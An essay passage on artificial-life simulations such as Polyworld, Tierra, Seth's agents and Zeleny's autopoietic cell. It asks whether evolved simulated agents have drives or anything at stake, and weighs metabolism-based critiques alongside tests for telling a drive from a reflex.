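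The "edge runners" mostly circled the border of the world. When enough agents did this, some died along the route and left food for the rest. To find a mate, a runner only had to go a little faster or slower than the others, run the opposite way, or stop and wait. Yaeger saw all of these behaviours. When barriers cut off part of the world, agents gathered along them too.

The "dervishes" evolved in a world with no wall at its border, where an agent that crossed the edge died at once. They turned rapidly all their lives, which kept them away from the edge but still brought them into contact with food and each other. In the talk, Yaeger wrote that they "carefully avoided the deadly edges". However, an agent that only moves in tight circles can stay away from the edge without detecting it, as long as it was born far enough away.

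The dervishes may also have responded to one another. The red colouring that signals fighting changed in waves that swept across whole populations, and neighbours tended to end up equally aggressive. Yaeger thought this suggested tit-for-tat, a strategy of treating others as they have just treated you. But the waves could also have come from more or less aggressive families outbreeding their neighbours, in which case each agent's aggression might have been fixed from birth.

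### What the simple strategies explain

Yaeger remarks that the behaviour of all four species would have been appropriate even if the agents had been blind. This was notable because he had built Polyworld on the assumption that evolution was bound to use vision. An agent that would live equally well blind is not seeking the food it sees, even if it looks purposeful to an observer.

The remark covers only vision, but a Polyworld brain also receives the agent's energy level. A blind edge runner could in principle use that input to stop and wait for a mate only when it had energy to spare. This is least plausible for the joggers, whose running, eating and mating hardly varied.

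Yaeger suggests that these strategies could serve as null hypotheses for some kinds of animal behaviour. A null hypothesis is the default explanation that researchers must rule out before accepting a more interesting one. Suppose a biologist finds beetles crowded into the corners of a tank and suspects that they are seeking shelter or company. In Polyworld, corners and walls obstruct agents that turn badly, and once a crowd has formed, its members have mates nearby. To claim that the beetles are seeking shelter or company, the biologist needs evidence that poor turning and nearby mates can't explain. She might show that the beetles cross open floor to reach a corner, or that they stop doing so when she provides shelter elsewhere.

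Yaeger also thought people would find organisms in a machine harder to anthropomorphise than natural ones and so would observe them with fewer preconceptions, but the words he and Levy chose for the joggers suggest otherwise.

### Grazing, fleeing and fighting back

In some runs the agents' behaviour was more varied and harder to explain as blind habits. Yaeger lists six behaviours: speeding up at the sight of something, running away from an attack, fighting back, slowing down at each patch of food, seeking out food and circling it, and following other agents. Speeding up at the sight of something was the first visual response to evolve.

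The more impressive items on the list were rare. Grazing, or slowing down at food, was absent from the early simulations, and Yaeger had seen only a few instances. Food-seeking and following appeared only in his latest run at the time of writing, though tens or hundreds of agents in that run showed them. They never appeared in agents with the older brains, in which every neuron connected to every other. Yaeger took this as a sign that the newer, evolved architectures were better suited to evolving useful behaviour.

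The rarity of such behaviour is weak evidence for the sceptic. It shows that an evolved population often gets by without it, but doesn't explain why some agents did graze or flee. Braitenberg's wiring can explain several of these behaviours. The food-seekers moved as if pulled by a magnet in the food, as a Braitenberg vehicle does when its wiring steers it towards a lamp. Yaeger says that an attraction to bright or moving objects would be enough to explain the agents' swarming and following.

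Grazing is more ambiguous. Yaeger describes it as noticing that one's energy is rising and staying put until the rise stops. A brain in Polyworld receives only the current energy level, so it would have to compare that level with an earlier one to detect a rise. A connection that reduced movement whenever green filled the view might produce much the same behaviour, and it would need no information about energy.

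The agents' responses to attack are the best candidates for behaviour that is more than a visual reflex. These agents have no sense of touch, so a systematic response to attack must begin with sight or with a loss of health-energy. An agent that fled when it saw red would be acting much like Braitenberg's coward, whereas one that fled when its health-energy fell would be responding to the quantity that determines whether it lives. Attacks from behind should distinguish these cases, because the agents' field of view is typically no wider than 120 degrees. Yaeger reports no such comparison. He also says that the neural architectures of the most sophisticated agents "have not been analyzed" and certainly should be.

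### Choosing without a chooser

Anil Seth looked inside his agents in *Evolving action selection and selective attention without action, attention, or selection* (1998), and asked whether an agent that appears to choose between food and water must contain something that does the choosing. Many earlier models assumed that it must. They had separate components for activities such as finding food or avoiding danger, and a mechanism to decide between them. Seth argued that this confuses behaviour with its causes. Behaviour depends on how an observer describes it, so one observer might say that a person moving their limbs in water is swimming, and another might call it underwater yoga.

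His agent has two wheels and no neurons. On each side, one sensor responds to food, one to water and one to traps, and each sensor connects to the wheel on its own side by three direct links. All the links are always active, and their combined output sets each wheel's speed. The agent has a food battery and a water battery, each of which holds up to 200 units and loses one unit at every step. Touching food or water refills the matching battery. The agent dies if it touches a trap or if both batteries run out.

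The best agents, from generation 430, behaved as if they were making sensible decisions. When Seth placed one between a cluster of food and a cluster of water, it collected all three pieces of food before turning back for the water. With one battery at 150 and the other at 100, an agent midway between food and water went to the one it was shorter of. If that one was much further away, it went to the other. When a trap suddenly appeared in its path, the agent could steer round it and still reach the food, but it hit the trap more often when its batteries were lower. Other researchers had called this kind of effect "varying attention", as though hunger had distracted the agent from danger.

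The links can account for this without anything that attends. Evolution set the shape of each link, including how a battery alters its output. Seth, in *The Ecology of Action Selection* (2007), gives the rule for a nearly identical model. Leaving out a second term that raises or lowers the output, it is

new output = old output × (1 + sensitivity × (battery level − 100) ÷ 100)

Suppose the link's sensitivity is 0.5, and a trap ahead and to the left produces an output of 0.6 at the left wheel and 0.5 at the right, so the agent veers right. With a full battery, the outputs become 0.9 and 0.75, a difference of 0.15. With the battery down to 20, they become 0.36 and 0.30, a difference of 0.06. The hungry agent turns away from the trap less sharply, and the food links have more influence on where it goes. These values are invented, and the real agents had 18 links working at once, but the example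 shows how a few multiplications could make an agent look reckless with hunger.

Seth bred his agents using an explicit score, the average level of their two batteries over a life of up to 800 steps, rather than by survival alone. Because an agent dies only when both batteries are empty, one that drank regularly and never ate could live out its full span. The score favoured agents that refilled the emptier battery, since refilling from 100 adds 100 units and refilling from 150 adds only 50. The experiment therefore shows that very simple wiring can produce apparent choice, but not that survival alone would favour this pattern.

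In his doctoral thesis, *On the relations between behaviour, mechanism, and environment* (2000), Seth reported further cases in which "surprisingly simple mechanisms" were enough to produce behaviour whose complexity researchers dispute. The finding complicates any theory that ties inner states to choice. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, argue that an organism needs pain to protect its body only if it can choose freely among actions. Even if they are right, seeing an animal weigh food against danger doesn't show that it can choose freely, because Seth's agents appear to weigh them too.

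### A simple mechanism can still be a drive

Seth's result supports the sceptic's claim that an agent can set priorities without a separate part for doing so. But it doesn't show that the agent has no drive, since an internal state can reflect a need and change behaviour without a planner or even a neuron. When both batteries run low, the agent is close to death, and the low levels change how it responds to food, water and traps. If those changes make it more likely to refill a battery in time, the mechanism is a very simple drive.

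The main evidence that evolution had put the battery signals to use is the agent's preference for whichever resource it was shorter of. The evolved links are much weaker evidence. Seth reports that every link, including those from the trap sensors, depended on one of the two batteries, and that each set of three links included some that depended on each battery. His genetic code made the first result almost inevitable, because it assigned a battery to every link and left hardly any way to switch off that battery's influence. The second result is also unremarkable, because random assignment would have produced a mix in all three sets about 42% of the time.

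The parsimony argument has a further weakness when the sceptic applies it to Polyworld. A reflex could be enough to produce a behaviour without being its cause. Evolution keeps wiring that works, which may be far more complicated than the task requires. The energy cost of neurons should favour smaller brains, but Yaeger only proposed checking whether brains were shrinking in stable populations such as the dervishes. Braitenberg's point about the difficulty of analysis therefore applies to the sceptic too, because the sceptic is also guessing at a mechanism from outside.

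A behaviour counts as a drive rather than a reflex if it depends on need, regardless of how much machinery produces it. A grazer that slows down for food only when its energy is low has a drive to eat, even if a single connection is responsible. A jogger with 200 neurons has no such drive if its eating neuron fires just as strongly when its energy store is full as when it is empty. Hungry and full agents may both stop at a patch of food, so distinguishing a drive from a reflex requires changing the energy signal while keeping everything else the agent senses the same.

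## The case that nothing is at stake for a simulated organism

Suppose someone ran that test on a Polyworld agent and found that it headed for food only when its energy was low. The agent would have a drive, but a critic could still deny that running out of energy was bad for it. Its energy is a number in the computer's memory, and the program deletes the agent when that number reaches zero because Yaeger wrote that rule.

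Without the rule that agents die when their health-energy runs out, a Polyworld agent with none left could have gone on moving, turning and eating. Health-energy has few other direct effects. It affects a signal to the agent's brain, how much damage the agent does when it attacks, and how much energy it can give a child. An experimenter could reverse the rule, so that agents died when their stores were full. Food would then be deadly, although neither the food nor the agents' bodies had changed. Nobody could make the same edit to a mouse, which starves because its cells can't work without fuel.

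The critic's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A situation can go well or badly for a system only if the system must keep producing itself in order to exist.
2. A simulated agent does not produce itself. The computer keeps it in existence, whatever it does, until a rule removes it.
3. So no situation can go well or badly for a simulated agent.

Critics who make this argument do not dispute that simulated agents have drives and functional valence, since those depend only on what signals do inside an agent. They deny that a situation can go well or badly for the agent itself, which is what having something at stake means. A Polyworld agent needs energy in the minimal sense that it stops existing without it. A candle flame needs oxygen in the same sense, but hardly anyone thinks that running out is bad for the flame. Having something at stake must therefore require more than having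 a need, and critics disagree about what else is required.

### Boden on making a body

Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, argues that nothing inside a computer could be alive, because life requires metabolism and virtual creatures don't have it. To conclude that nothing is at stake for a simulated organism, a critic must add that things can go well or badly only for living things. Many people would accept that premise, but Boden doesn't set out to prove it.

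Whether anything is at stake for a simulated organism depends largely on what "metabolism" means. In the weakest sense, it means depending on energy, and virtual creatures meet this definition because cutting the computer's power destroys them. In a stronger sense, each individual has its own finite supply of energy, spends it on what it does, and dies when it runs out. Polyworld and many other programs model this, but Boden points out that the energy stores in such programs are simulated. Elmer and Elsie, two mechanical "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950, had real energy stores. They moved around the floor and stopped now and then to recharge their batteries.

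Biologists use a still stricter definition of metabolism, in which an organism uses energy to build and maintain its body as well as to move it. The organism has to make its own molecules, store energy for times when none is available, and deal with the waste. Grey Walter's robots Elmer and Elsie don't meet this definition because he built their bodies, which would have stayed intact even with flat batteries.

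Polyworld's energy equation shows that its agents are far from having anything at stake. The equation's fixed energy drain does not maintain an agent's body, although it resembles the energy a living body uses for upkeep. An agent's genes set its size and its body never wears out, so nothing would decay if the experimenter set the drain to zero.

Boden doesn't think a more detailed simulation would help. She discusses *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game whose inhabitants, the norns, have 255 simulated chemicals and reactions that stand for digestion, poisoning and the making of antibodies. The norns still contain no glucose, and in her view they neither enjoy their lives nor suffer. She concedes that norns really do learn, because their behaviour changes as a result of what has happened to them, although words such as "eat" and "hungry" strictly belong in quotation marks when they describe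 norns. By the same reasoning, an agent in Ackley and Littman's world really does evaluate its situation, in the functional sense, even though the plant it rates highly contains no food.

Boden argues against dropping metabolism from the definition of life. She says that biology keeps confirming how central metabolism is, and that the only motive for dropping it is a view of life as pure information, which assumes the point in dispute. Her first argument is weaker than it looks, because biologists have only one example, life on Earth, and so can't tell which of its features are essential, as the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) points out in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, take a position between the two. They write that nobody has produced a convincing living system in a computer, but that there are no hard arguments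 that life can't be a computational process.

### Other accounts of what is missing

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), also gives metabolism a central place, but for a different reason. He describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food by comparing the levels of good and bad chemicals around it with the levels a few seconds before. It swims straight on if things are improving and tumbles in a random direction if they are getting worse. Ackley and Littman's agents similarly subtract their last evaluation from their present one. Godfrey-Smith thinks the bacterium's comparison matters because it helps to maintain a metabolism and a boundary between the cell and its surroundings. In his view, this gives the bacterium a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera has, though he doesn't think that this alone would make it feel anything.

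Godfrey-Smith argues that a living system and a computer that both learn are doing different things when you look closely enough. A neuron that receives the same stimulus repeatedly responds a little differently each time, because living structures change merely through use. Engineers design computers so that running a program changes the hardware as little as possible. He doesn't claim that computers only pretend to process information or that life needs particular chemicals. He would accept an artificial system that did what living cells do, but he expects it to come from a different line of work than today's AI and robotics. Rosenberg (2018) replies in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that Godfrey-Smith fails to connect life, simple cognition and experience as he hoped to, largely because of what metabolism is like and how it divides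 into modules.

Ezequiel Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, identifies a cognitive system by its "operational closure", which roughly means that its processes form a network in which each depends on others and helps to keep others going. In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, he argues that self-production isn't enough and adds "adaptivity", an organism's ability to regulate itself in relation to the conditions it needs to survive. This would explain why the candle doesn't qualify. Its flame helps to keep itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't adjust when the wax runs low. A Polyworld agent has the opposite problem, because although it might well change its behaviour when its energy falls, that behaviour doesn't produce its body.

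Howard Pattee argues on physical grounds that a simulation of life, however good, is not a realisation of it. In *The Physics of Symbols* he places Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, and Holland's Echo among the models that disregard elementary physical laws altogether. According to the philosopher Evan Thompson, Pattee also asked whether a living thing must combine a symbolic genotype with a material phenotype, meaning genes that work as a code and a body made of matter. In Polyworld both the genes and the body are numbers, so a gene for size can't run into a physical limit that the programmer never thought of, as a gene for large bones might in a real animal.

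These critics would therefore accept different remedies. A robot that built and repaired itself from raw materials through its own chemistry might satisfy Boden, but a much more detailed Polyworld would not. Di Paolo's definitions concern how processes depend on one another, so they less clearly rule out everything inside a computer.

### Polyworld and the criteria for life

Yaeger addresses the question himself by going through the eight properties of life that Farmer and Belin proposed, one at a time.

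| Property | How Polyworld's agents might satisfy it | Limits and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Being a pattern, not a particular object | They are patterns in a computer | Yaeger sees none |
| Self-reproduction | They mate when their brains make them | The program copies the genes |
| A stored description of itself | Each has a genome | The genetic code can't evolve |
| Metabolism | They turn food into energy for acting and thinking | There is one nutrient, and the process is very simple |
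| Interaction with surroundings | They eat, fight and respond to one another | Only the more sophisticated agents respond to changes |
| Interdependent parts | Cutting a brain in two would not give two similar agents | Yaeger sees none |
| Stability under small changes | The same species reappeared in different runs, despite programming errors | This concerns species more than individuals |
| Ability to evolve | They do evolve | They could not evolve a sense of smell unless a programmer intervened |

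He concludes that the agents come "surprisingly close" to meeting the criteria and may meet all of them. He also asks whether the complexity of metabolism matters if its basic function is the same.

That depends on which function he means. Polyworld has a simple version of turning food into the ability to act, but no version of building and repairing a body. Godfrey-Smith's account of cells also gives some reason to think that the complexity matters. Even the simplest known cells use many hundreds of chemicals, and he suspects that they never had a simple metabolism to evolve from. Real chemicals have side effects, so early life probably had to bring order to reactions that were already complicated.

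Yaeger concedes that reproduction in Polyworld is "an assumed capability", since the program does the copying, crossover and mutation. He argues that every simulation must take something for granted, and that even one that began with molecules would assume its physics. He adds that giraffes evolved long necks because long necks were useful, however their genes were copied, and that a biological virus also depends on copying machinery in its host.

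These are reasonable replies about reproduction and evolution, but they do little to show that anything is at stake for a simulated organism. Godfrey-Smith leaves viruses out of his discussion of organisms because they have no metabolism, which makes the virus a particularly awkward comparison. More importantly, nothing on the list requires an individual to keep itself in existence. An agent could have all eight properties while the computer preserved its body without any effort from the agent, so the list does not refute the critic's second premise.

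### Programs that copy themselves

Tierra is a harder case. Ray says he wants to synthesise life, not simulate it, and counts anything as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. Each organism in Tierra is a short computer program. He wrote the first one himself, which had 80 instructions, and released it into a block of memory with room for 60,000.

The program finds the markers at its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then allocates a block of memory of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and starts the copy running as a separate organism. This takes 839 steps the first time and 813 for each later copy. An organism's body and its genes are the same string of instructions.

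An organism in Tierra can lose the ability to copy its genes, whereas an agent in Polyworld cannot, because the simulator does the copying. In one Tierra organism, a mutation in one bit of instruction 42 turned a marker for the start of the copying routine into a marker for the end of the organism. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only the first 45, which left out the copying routine. Its offspring were parasites that nobody had designed. They could not reproduce alone, but they could reproduce near an organism of the original kind by running that organism's copying routine. Yaeger is right that even a healthy organism relies on a built-in instruction that copies one item at a time, but the rest of the procedure is in the organism's own code.

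Tierra also weakens the complaint that simulated energy is only a number. Ray treats processor time as the equivalent of energy, and memory as the equivalent of space. Both are real resources, and a program that takes more of either leaves less for the others. But the processor that each organism appears to have is software. Ray chose this design partly for safety, so that escaped organisms would be "nothing more than data on a real computer", a phrase that also expresses Boden and Pattee's objection.

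The claim that the computer keeps an organism running whatever it does is true in a slightly weaker form. In Tierra, the system gives each organism a turn on the processor, so organisms don't have to find processor time. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts killing whichever organism is at the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom. An organism moves up when it makes certain errors and can move down by successfully carrying out two difficult instructions, so its behavior affects how long it lives. But killing it only takes away its processor time and its protected memory. The code stays where it was, and at that moment a dead organism may be identical to a living one.

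Unlike bodies in Polyworld, Tierran bodies decay. The system flips a random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions it executes. The memory holds 300,000 bits and an 80-instruction organism occupies 400 of them, so a flip hits any one organism about once for every 7.5 million instructions the system executes. If 375 organisms share the processor equally, each executes about 20,000 instructions in that time, enough to copy itself nearly 25 times. Early in a run, organisms usually reproduce only once before the reaper kills them, so one that could repair its own code would gain almost nothing. The organisms Ray describes produce only copies of themselves, but if he had made decay much faster and the reaper less active, selection might have favoured repair. A program that constantly restored its own damaged instructions would be producing itself in something like the sense the critic requires.

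### A cell that repairs its own wall

The critic's second premise is harder to defend when applied to a model that did not evolve. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are "autopoietic", or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces its own parts, including the boundary that separates it from everything else. Milan Zeleny turned the idea into a computer model in 1977, and Boden describes the model in detail.

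Zeleny's world is a flat grid with about twenty rules. Some squares hold raw material, and a few hold a catalyst. When a catalyst meets two units of raw material, the two units become one link and leave a hole. Links join into chains, and a chain can close into a ring around the catalyst. The ring works as a membrane, because raw material can pass through it but the catalyst and loose links can't. Links break down into raw material at random, which opens gaps in the ring that new links made inside it can fill.

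Suppose a ring has 12 links, each with a 1% chance of breaking down at every step. A gap will open about once every eight steps, and the catalyst must use about two units of raw material to replace each lost link. If raw material runs short, gaps stay open, the catalyst can drift out, and the cell soon falls apart. No rule refers to cells or sets when one should die. The cell needs raw material because it lasts only as long as its own reactions replace what it loses. The computer maintains only the grid and the rules, so it doesn't keep the cell in existence regardless of what the cell does.

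Zeleny wrote the rule for breaking links, just as Yaeger wrote the rule for deleting agents. Yaeger himself remarks that the physics of such grid worlds is as much an invention as his software genetics. But removing Polyworld's death rule would leave its agents' bodies unchanged, whereas stopping links from breaking would make Zeleny's cell immortal by changing the material it consists of. A biologist might do the same to a living cell if she could make proteins that never degraded.

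None of the three men thought the model was alive. Maturana and Varela held that a living thing must make itself in physical space, and the cell exists only on a grid in a computer. Boden's and Pattee's objections therefore still apply. A real cell's matter disperses when it fails, but the failure of Zeleny's cell only changes some values in memory and leaves the chips that store them undamaged. A defender can cite the first property on Farmer and Belin's list and say that the pattern is what matters, and that it is lost in both cases. The argument goes little further than this. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, calls the belief that computation could be enough for life "a matter of faith", and the opposite belief has little more support.

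Di Paolo's requirement gives a better reason to doubt that anything is at stake for this particular cell. Its membrane closes a gap when a link happens to be in the right place, but the cell does nothing different as raw material runs low, so in that respect it is like the candle flame. It also can't sense danger and has no offspring, so selection can't act on it. Polyworld's agents are selected by survival and their behaviour might respond to need, but they don't make their own bodies. Tierra's organisms copy themselves but don't repair themselves. A system whose organisms built and repaired their own bodies, responded to need, and reproduced under selection would be a much better test than any of the three.

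### Stakes without a metabolism

Some researchers reject the critic's first premise, that only a system that must keep producing itself can have anything at stake. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) defines autonomy by behaviour, separately from the metabolic processes that build a body. An autonomous agent keeps certain essential variables within the limits needed for survival by adjusting how it interacts with its surroundings. Seth's two-wheeled agent comes close to meeting this definition. Its essential variables would be its two battery levels, which affect how it steers. But Seth wrote the rule that kills the agent when both batteries are empty, so the complaint about arbitrary deletion rules still applies.

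Di Paolo begins with organisms but also asks whether habits might count as autonomous in their own right. Polyworld's learning rule shows how this could work, with a habit lasting only because it keeps producing the activity that sustains it. In the earlier example, a connection gained 0.012 in strength at each step because the neurons at both ends were active. The program can also make connections fade. If they lose 1% of their strength per step, a connection with a strength of 1.2 loses 0.012, which cancels the gain as long as the agent keeps using the connection in the same way. If the receiving neuron's activation drops to 0.5, the learning rule adds nothing and the connection loses half its strength in about 69 steps.

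Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, go further and try to explain success and failure at this level. They discuss a well-known mistake infants make. After finding a toy several times in one place, an infant keeps reaching there even after watching someone hide it in another. On their account, the reach is an error because the infant's goals and ways of acting no longer match. They present this as an alternative to explaining purposes by evolutionary selection. If they are right, an agent could have standards of its own without a metabolism, but it would not get them merely by descending from survivors.

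This way of rejecting the premise has an odd result when applied to survival. Suppose a Polyworld agent has a habit of turning in tight circles, and each turn strengthens the connections that produce the next one. The habit could maintain itself while the agent starved. If anything were at stake, it would be whether the habit continued, and the agent's death would matter only because it ended the circling.

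## Whether evolved agents act on an internal state of need

An experimenter can measure the difference between an agent that circles while it starves and one that looks for food when its energy is low, whether or not anything is at stake for either of them. The measurement takes some care, because low energy can change an agent's behavior without its brain registering the shortage.

### Four tests for a drive

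Four tests help to separate a drive from a reflex:

1. The same-scene test. The experimenter puts an agent in front of the same things twice, once with a full energy store and once with a nearly empty one. An agent with a drive behaves differently the second time.
2. The cut-signal test. The experimenter cuts or freezes the signal that carries the energy level to the brain and leaves everything else alone. If the signal was responsible for the difference in behaviour, the difference disappears.
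3. The two-needs test. An agent that needs both food and water goes for whichever it is more urgently short of, allowing for distance.
4. The learned-preference test. An agent that has learned where to find food loses interest once it has eaten enough, although the food is still there.

A reflex fails the same-scene test by definition, but passing the test is weaker evidence that an agent acts on an internal state of need, because behaviour can vary for other reasons. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, evolved foraging agents with recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another and can retain information about the past. An agent that relies on memory might ignore a plant because of something it met earlier, even if its energy has not changed. Low energy can also affect the body directly, as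 when a weak battery slows a robot's approach to food, whatever its control program computes.

The cut-signal test deals with both problems. When the experimenter freezes the signal at "full", a starving agent should act like a full one, and when she freezes it at "empty", a full agent should act like a starving one. Experimenters did something like the second test when they switched on the hunger neurons of well-fed mice. An agent that passes both tests has a drive, provided that the change in behaviour helps to meet the need. An agent that fled from food when its energy was low could pass both tests, but it would not have a drive because fleeing would not help it to get energy.

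The two-needs test rules out a general signal that makes an agent more active when anything runs short. The learned-preference test applies only to agents that learn, and an experimenter has to check that the agent hasn't just learned that the food is gone.

### A drive written by the modeller

Some researchers write a drive into the agent. The standard formula comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They describe the body as a list of levels, such as glucose, water and temperature, and give each one a set point, its ideal value. Drive is the distance from the set point, and reward is the fall in drive:

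drive = (sum of |set point − level|ⁿ over all levels)^(1/m)

reward = drive before − drive after

The numbers n and m control how steeply drive grows. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 to match how animals behave. If n is 4 and m is 2, a single deficit produces a drive equal to its square. The table uses these values to show how a meal worth 4 units of energy affects four invented agents.

| Energy before the meal | Water | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
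|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 below set point | At set point | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 6 below set point | At set point | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| At set point | At set point | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| 10 below set point | 10 below set point | 141 | 106 | 35 |

The same meal is worth twice as much to the hungriest agent as to the moderately hungry one, and it has negative value for the full one. Thirst cuts the meal's value to the hungriest agent by almost half. Similarly, in animals, rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

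Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, as long as it values immediate rewards more than later ones. The proof fails without that condition. If an agent's energy deficit goes from 10 to 6 to 2, its rewards are 64 and 32, for a total of 96. If the deficit goes from 10 to 20 to 2, the rewards are −300 and 396, and the total is still 96, although the agent may have come close to death. An agent that discounts the second reward by 10% gets 92.8 from the safe route and only 56.4 from the dangerous one.

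They also simulated an experiment that resembles the learned-preference test. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disabled the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. The animals that got water by mouth started pecking the yellow key but later pecked it less, while the other group never started. In the simulation, pecking in the first group declined because the agent's water level was approaching its set point, even though the agent still expected the key to deliver water. Agents in the second group couldn't taste the water, so they never learned to expect any from the key.

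An agent built on this formula passes three of the tests almost automatically, because the modeller has made its reward depend on its internal state of need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution might determine the set point and the values of n and m, but they chose these themselves in their simulations.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, tries to avoid an arbitrary reward by using the logarithm of the agent's probability of surviving the next step. In his test world, a battery holds up to 100 units, and the survival probability is exp(−(battery − 60)² ÷ 1,000), so an agent with a full battery has only about a 20% chance of surviving the next step. Eating a harmful object halves the survival probability. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives −(battery − 60)² ÷ 1,000, so the reward again depends on the distance from a set point, here 60. Yoshida still chose that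 set point, but he put it in the survival rule rather than directly in the reward.

### Agents that stop mating when their energy is low

Evolution played a larger role in the model from *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, 2001). Its world is like a much simpler Polyworld. It is a line of 900 cells, where patches of grass appear at random and last 20 steps. An agent sees only its own cell and the cells on either side. At each step it rests, moves one cell, jumps several cells in a random direction, eats or tries to mate. It dies when its energy reaches zero. The model uses no explicit fitness score to choose which agents breed.

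If resting costs 1 unit of energy, then eating costs 2, moving costs 4, and jumping or trying to mate costs 20. A patch of grass provides 200 units. A new child receives 1,000 from its parents. The program also turns each agent's energy into two "motivations", which its brain receives as inputs:

motivation to eat = 1 − energy ÷ 10,000, with a minimum of 0

motivation to mate = energy ÷ 5,000, with a maximum of 1

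Between 2,000 and 8,000 units, an agent's motivation to eat falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and its motivation to mate rises from 0.4 to 1. These motivations are two of the agent's nine inputs. The other seven represent the food in view, any neighbours, and how motivated those neighbours are to mate. Each input connects directly to seven neurons, one for each possible action, and the agent performs the action whose neuron is most active. The genome sets the strengths of all 63 connections.

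Burtsev and colleagues gave all 200 founders the same instincts: to eat or approach any grass they saw, to try to mate with any neighbour, and to jump away if they had neighbours on both sides. The connections from the two motivations all started at zero, so the founders behaved the same way whether they were full or starving, and any dependence on need had to evolve.

Burtsev and colleagues describe agents that evolved to act on an internal state of need. Those with little energy stopped trying to mate and only ate or rested, while those with plenty mostly tried to mate and ate only sometimes. Resting instead of trying to mate saves a hungry agent a great deal of energy, because 300 units will last for 15 attempts at mating or 300 steps of rest. Very few connections are enough to produce the change. As an invented example, suppose a neighbour adds 1 to the mating neuron, and the neuron's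 connections from the motivations to eat and to mate have evolved strengths of −1.5 and +0.5. At 2,000 units of energy the neuron's total is 1 − 1.2 + 0.2, or 0, and at 8,000 it is 1 − 0.3 + 0.5, or 1.2. If the resting neuron's total is 0.5, the hungry agent rests beside its neighbour and the well-fed one tries to mate.

The agents therefore pass the same-scene test, although Burtsev and colleagues don't report how often each action occurred at each energy level. They probably pass the cut-signal test too, because their neural network has a single layer and no memory, and the two motivations are its only inputs that depend on the agent's own energy. If an experimenter held both motivations constant, an agent that saw the same things would have to choose the same action at any energy level.

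Burtsev and colleagues suppressed the signals for whole runs, rather than freezing them in agents that had already evolved, and compared how the populations fared. When grass appeared in each cell with a probability of 1 in 2,000 per step, populations died out with or without the signals. At 1 in 200, only the population with signals survived. At 1 in 20, both survived, but the population with signals ended up larger. Agents without signals kept the instincts for eating and mating and evolved a habit of resting when they saw nothing. They could live by reflex if food was plentiful enough, as Polyworld's joggers did.

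The comparison suggests that a need signal helps a population, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Burtsev and colleagues show example runs but do not say how often each outcome occurred. Suppressing the motivations may also have removed more than an agent's sense of its own energy. Agents normally see how motivated their neighbours are to mate, and a mating attempt fails unless the neighbour cooperates. If fixing the motivations made all neighbours look equally motivated, as seems likely, agents in those runs would have wasted more energy on attempts that failed.

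The model also doesn't provide a two-needs test, although its designers describe energy and reproduction as two needs. An agent can live out its life without mating, so reproduction isn't strictly a need. Both motivations also depend on the same energy store. When an agent has less than 5,000 units of energy, its motivation to eat is always 1 minus half its motivation to mate, so it can never be urgently short of one thing and well supplied with the other.

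Burtsev and colleagues describe the result as the emergence of purposeful behaviour and a simple control hierarchy, in which the motivations switch the reflexes on and off. The network has only one layer, so the hierarchy is in the agents' behaviour rather than in separate higher and lower parts of the brain.

### When sensing hunger is worth it

An agent with two separate needs might survive without sensing either of them. Saglimbeni and Parisi (2011), in *Input from the External Environment and Input from within the Body*, evolved organisms that had to eat and drink in equal amounts to survive. In some environments, the organisms evolved suitable behaviour without any information about their bodies' energy and water levels, but in others their brains needed that information, in the form of hunger and thirst.

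The layout of the world could produce this kind of difference. If food and water are scattered evenly, an agent that goes to whatever is nearest will eat and drink about equally often without registering either need. If all the food is on one side and all the water on the other, the same agent may stay among the food until it dies of thirst, while an agent with a thirst signal would leave.

Selection for survival does not guarantee a hunger drive, even in organisms that die without food. But finding that one population survives by reflex does not show that others do, because a different simulated world may select against reflexes.

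The experiments so far leave open where a need signal comes from. Batali and Grundy's complaint about the ready-made inputs in Ackley and Littman's agents also applies to the motivations in Burtsev and colleagues' agents. Acerbi and Parisi (2007), in *The evolution of pain*, partly answered it. In their first simulation, organisms looked for food but could suffer damage, which healed faster if they rested. One input was 1 when the organism was in pain and 0 otherwise, and it connected directly to the two outputs that controlled turning and distance travelled. All the connections started at random strengths, and the organisms evolved to stop looking for food while they were in pain.

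A single strong negative connection from the pain input to the distance output would be enough to make a damaged organism rest, so it would also count as a simple drive. The organisms pass the same-scene test for damage, unless damage also slowed them directly.

In the second simulation, Acerbi and Parisi let the pain signal evolve, and the organisms' bodies developed a tendency to send it to the nervous system when damaged. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that evolution can produce a signal of need as well as the response to it. The result is still modest, because the designers had already decided that damage would exist, that rest would heal it, and that a body could signal it.

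### Extra circuits and evolved rewards

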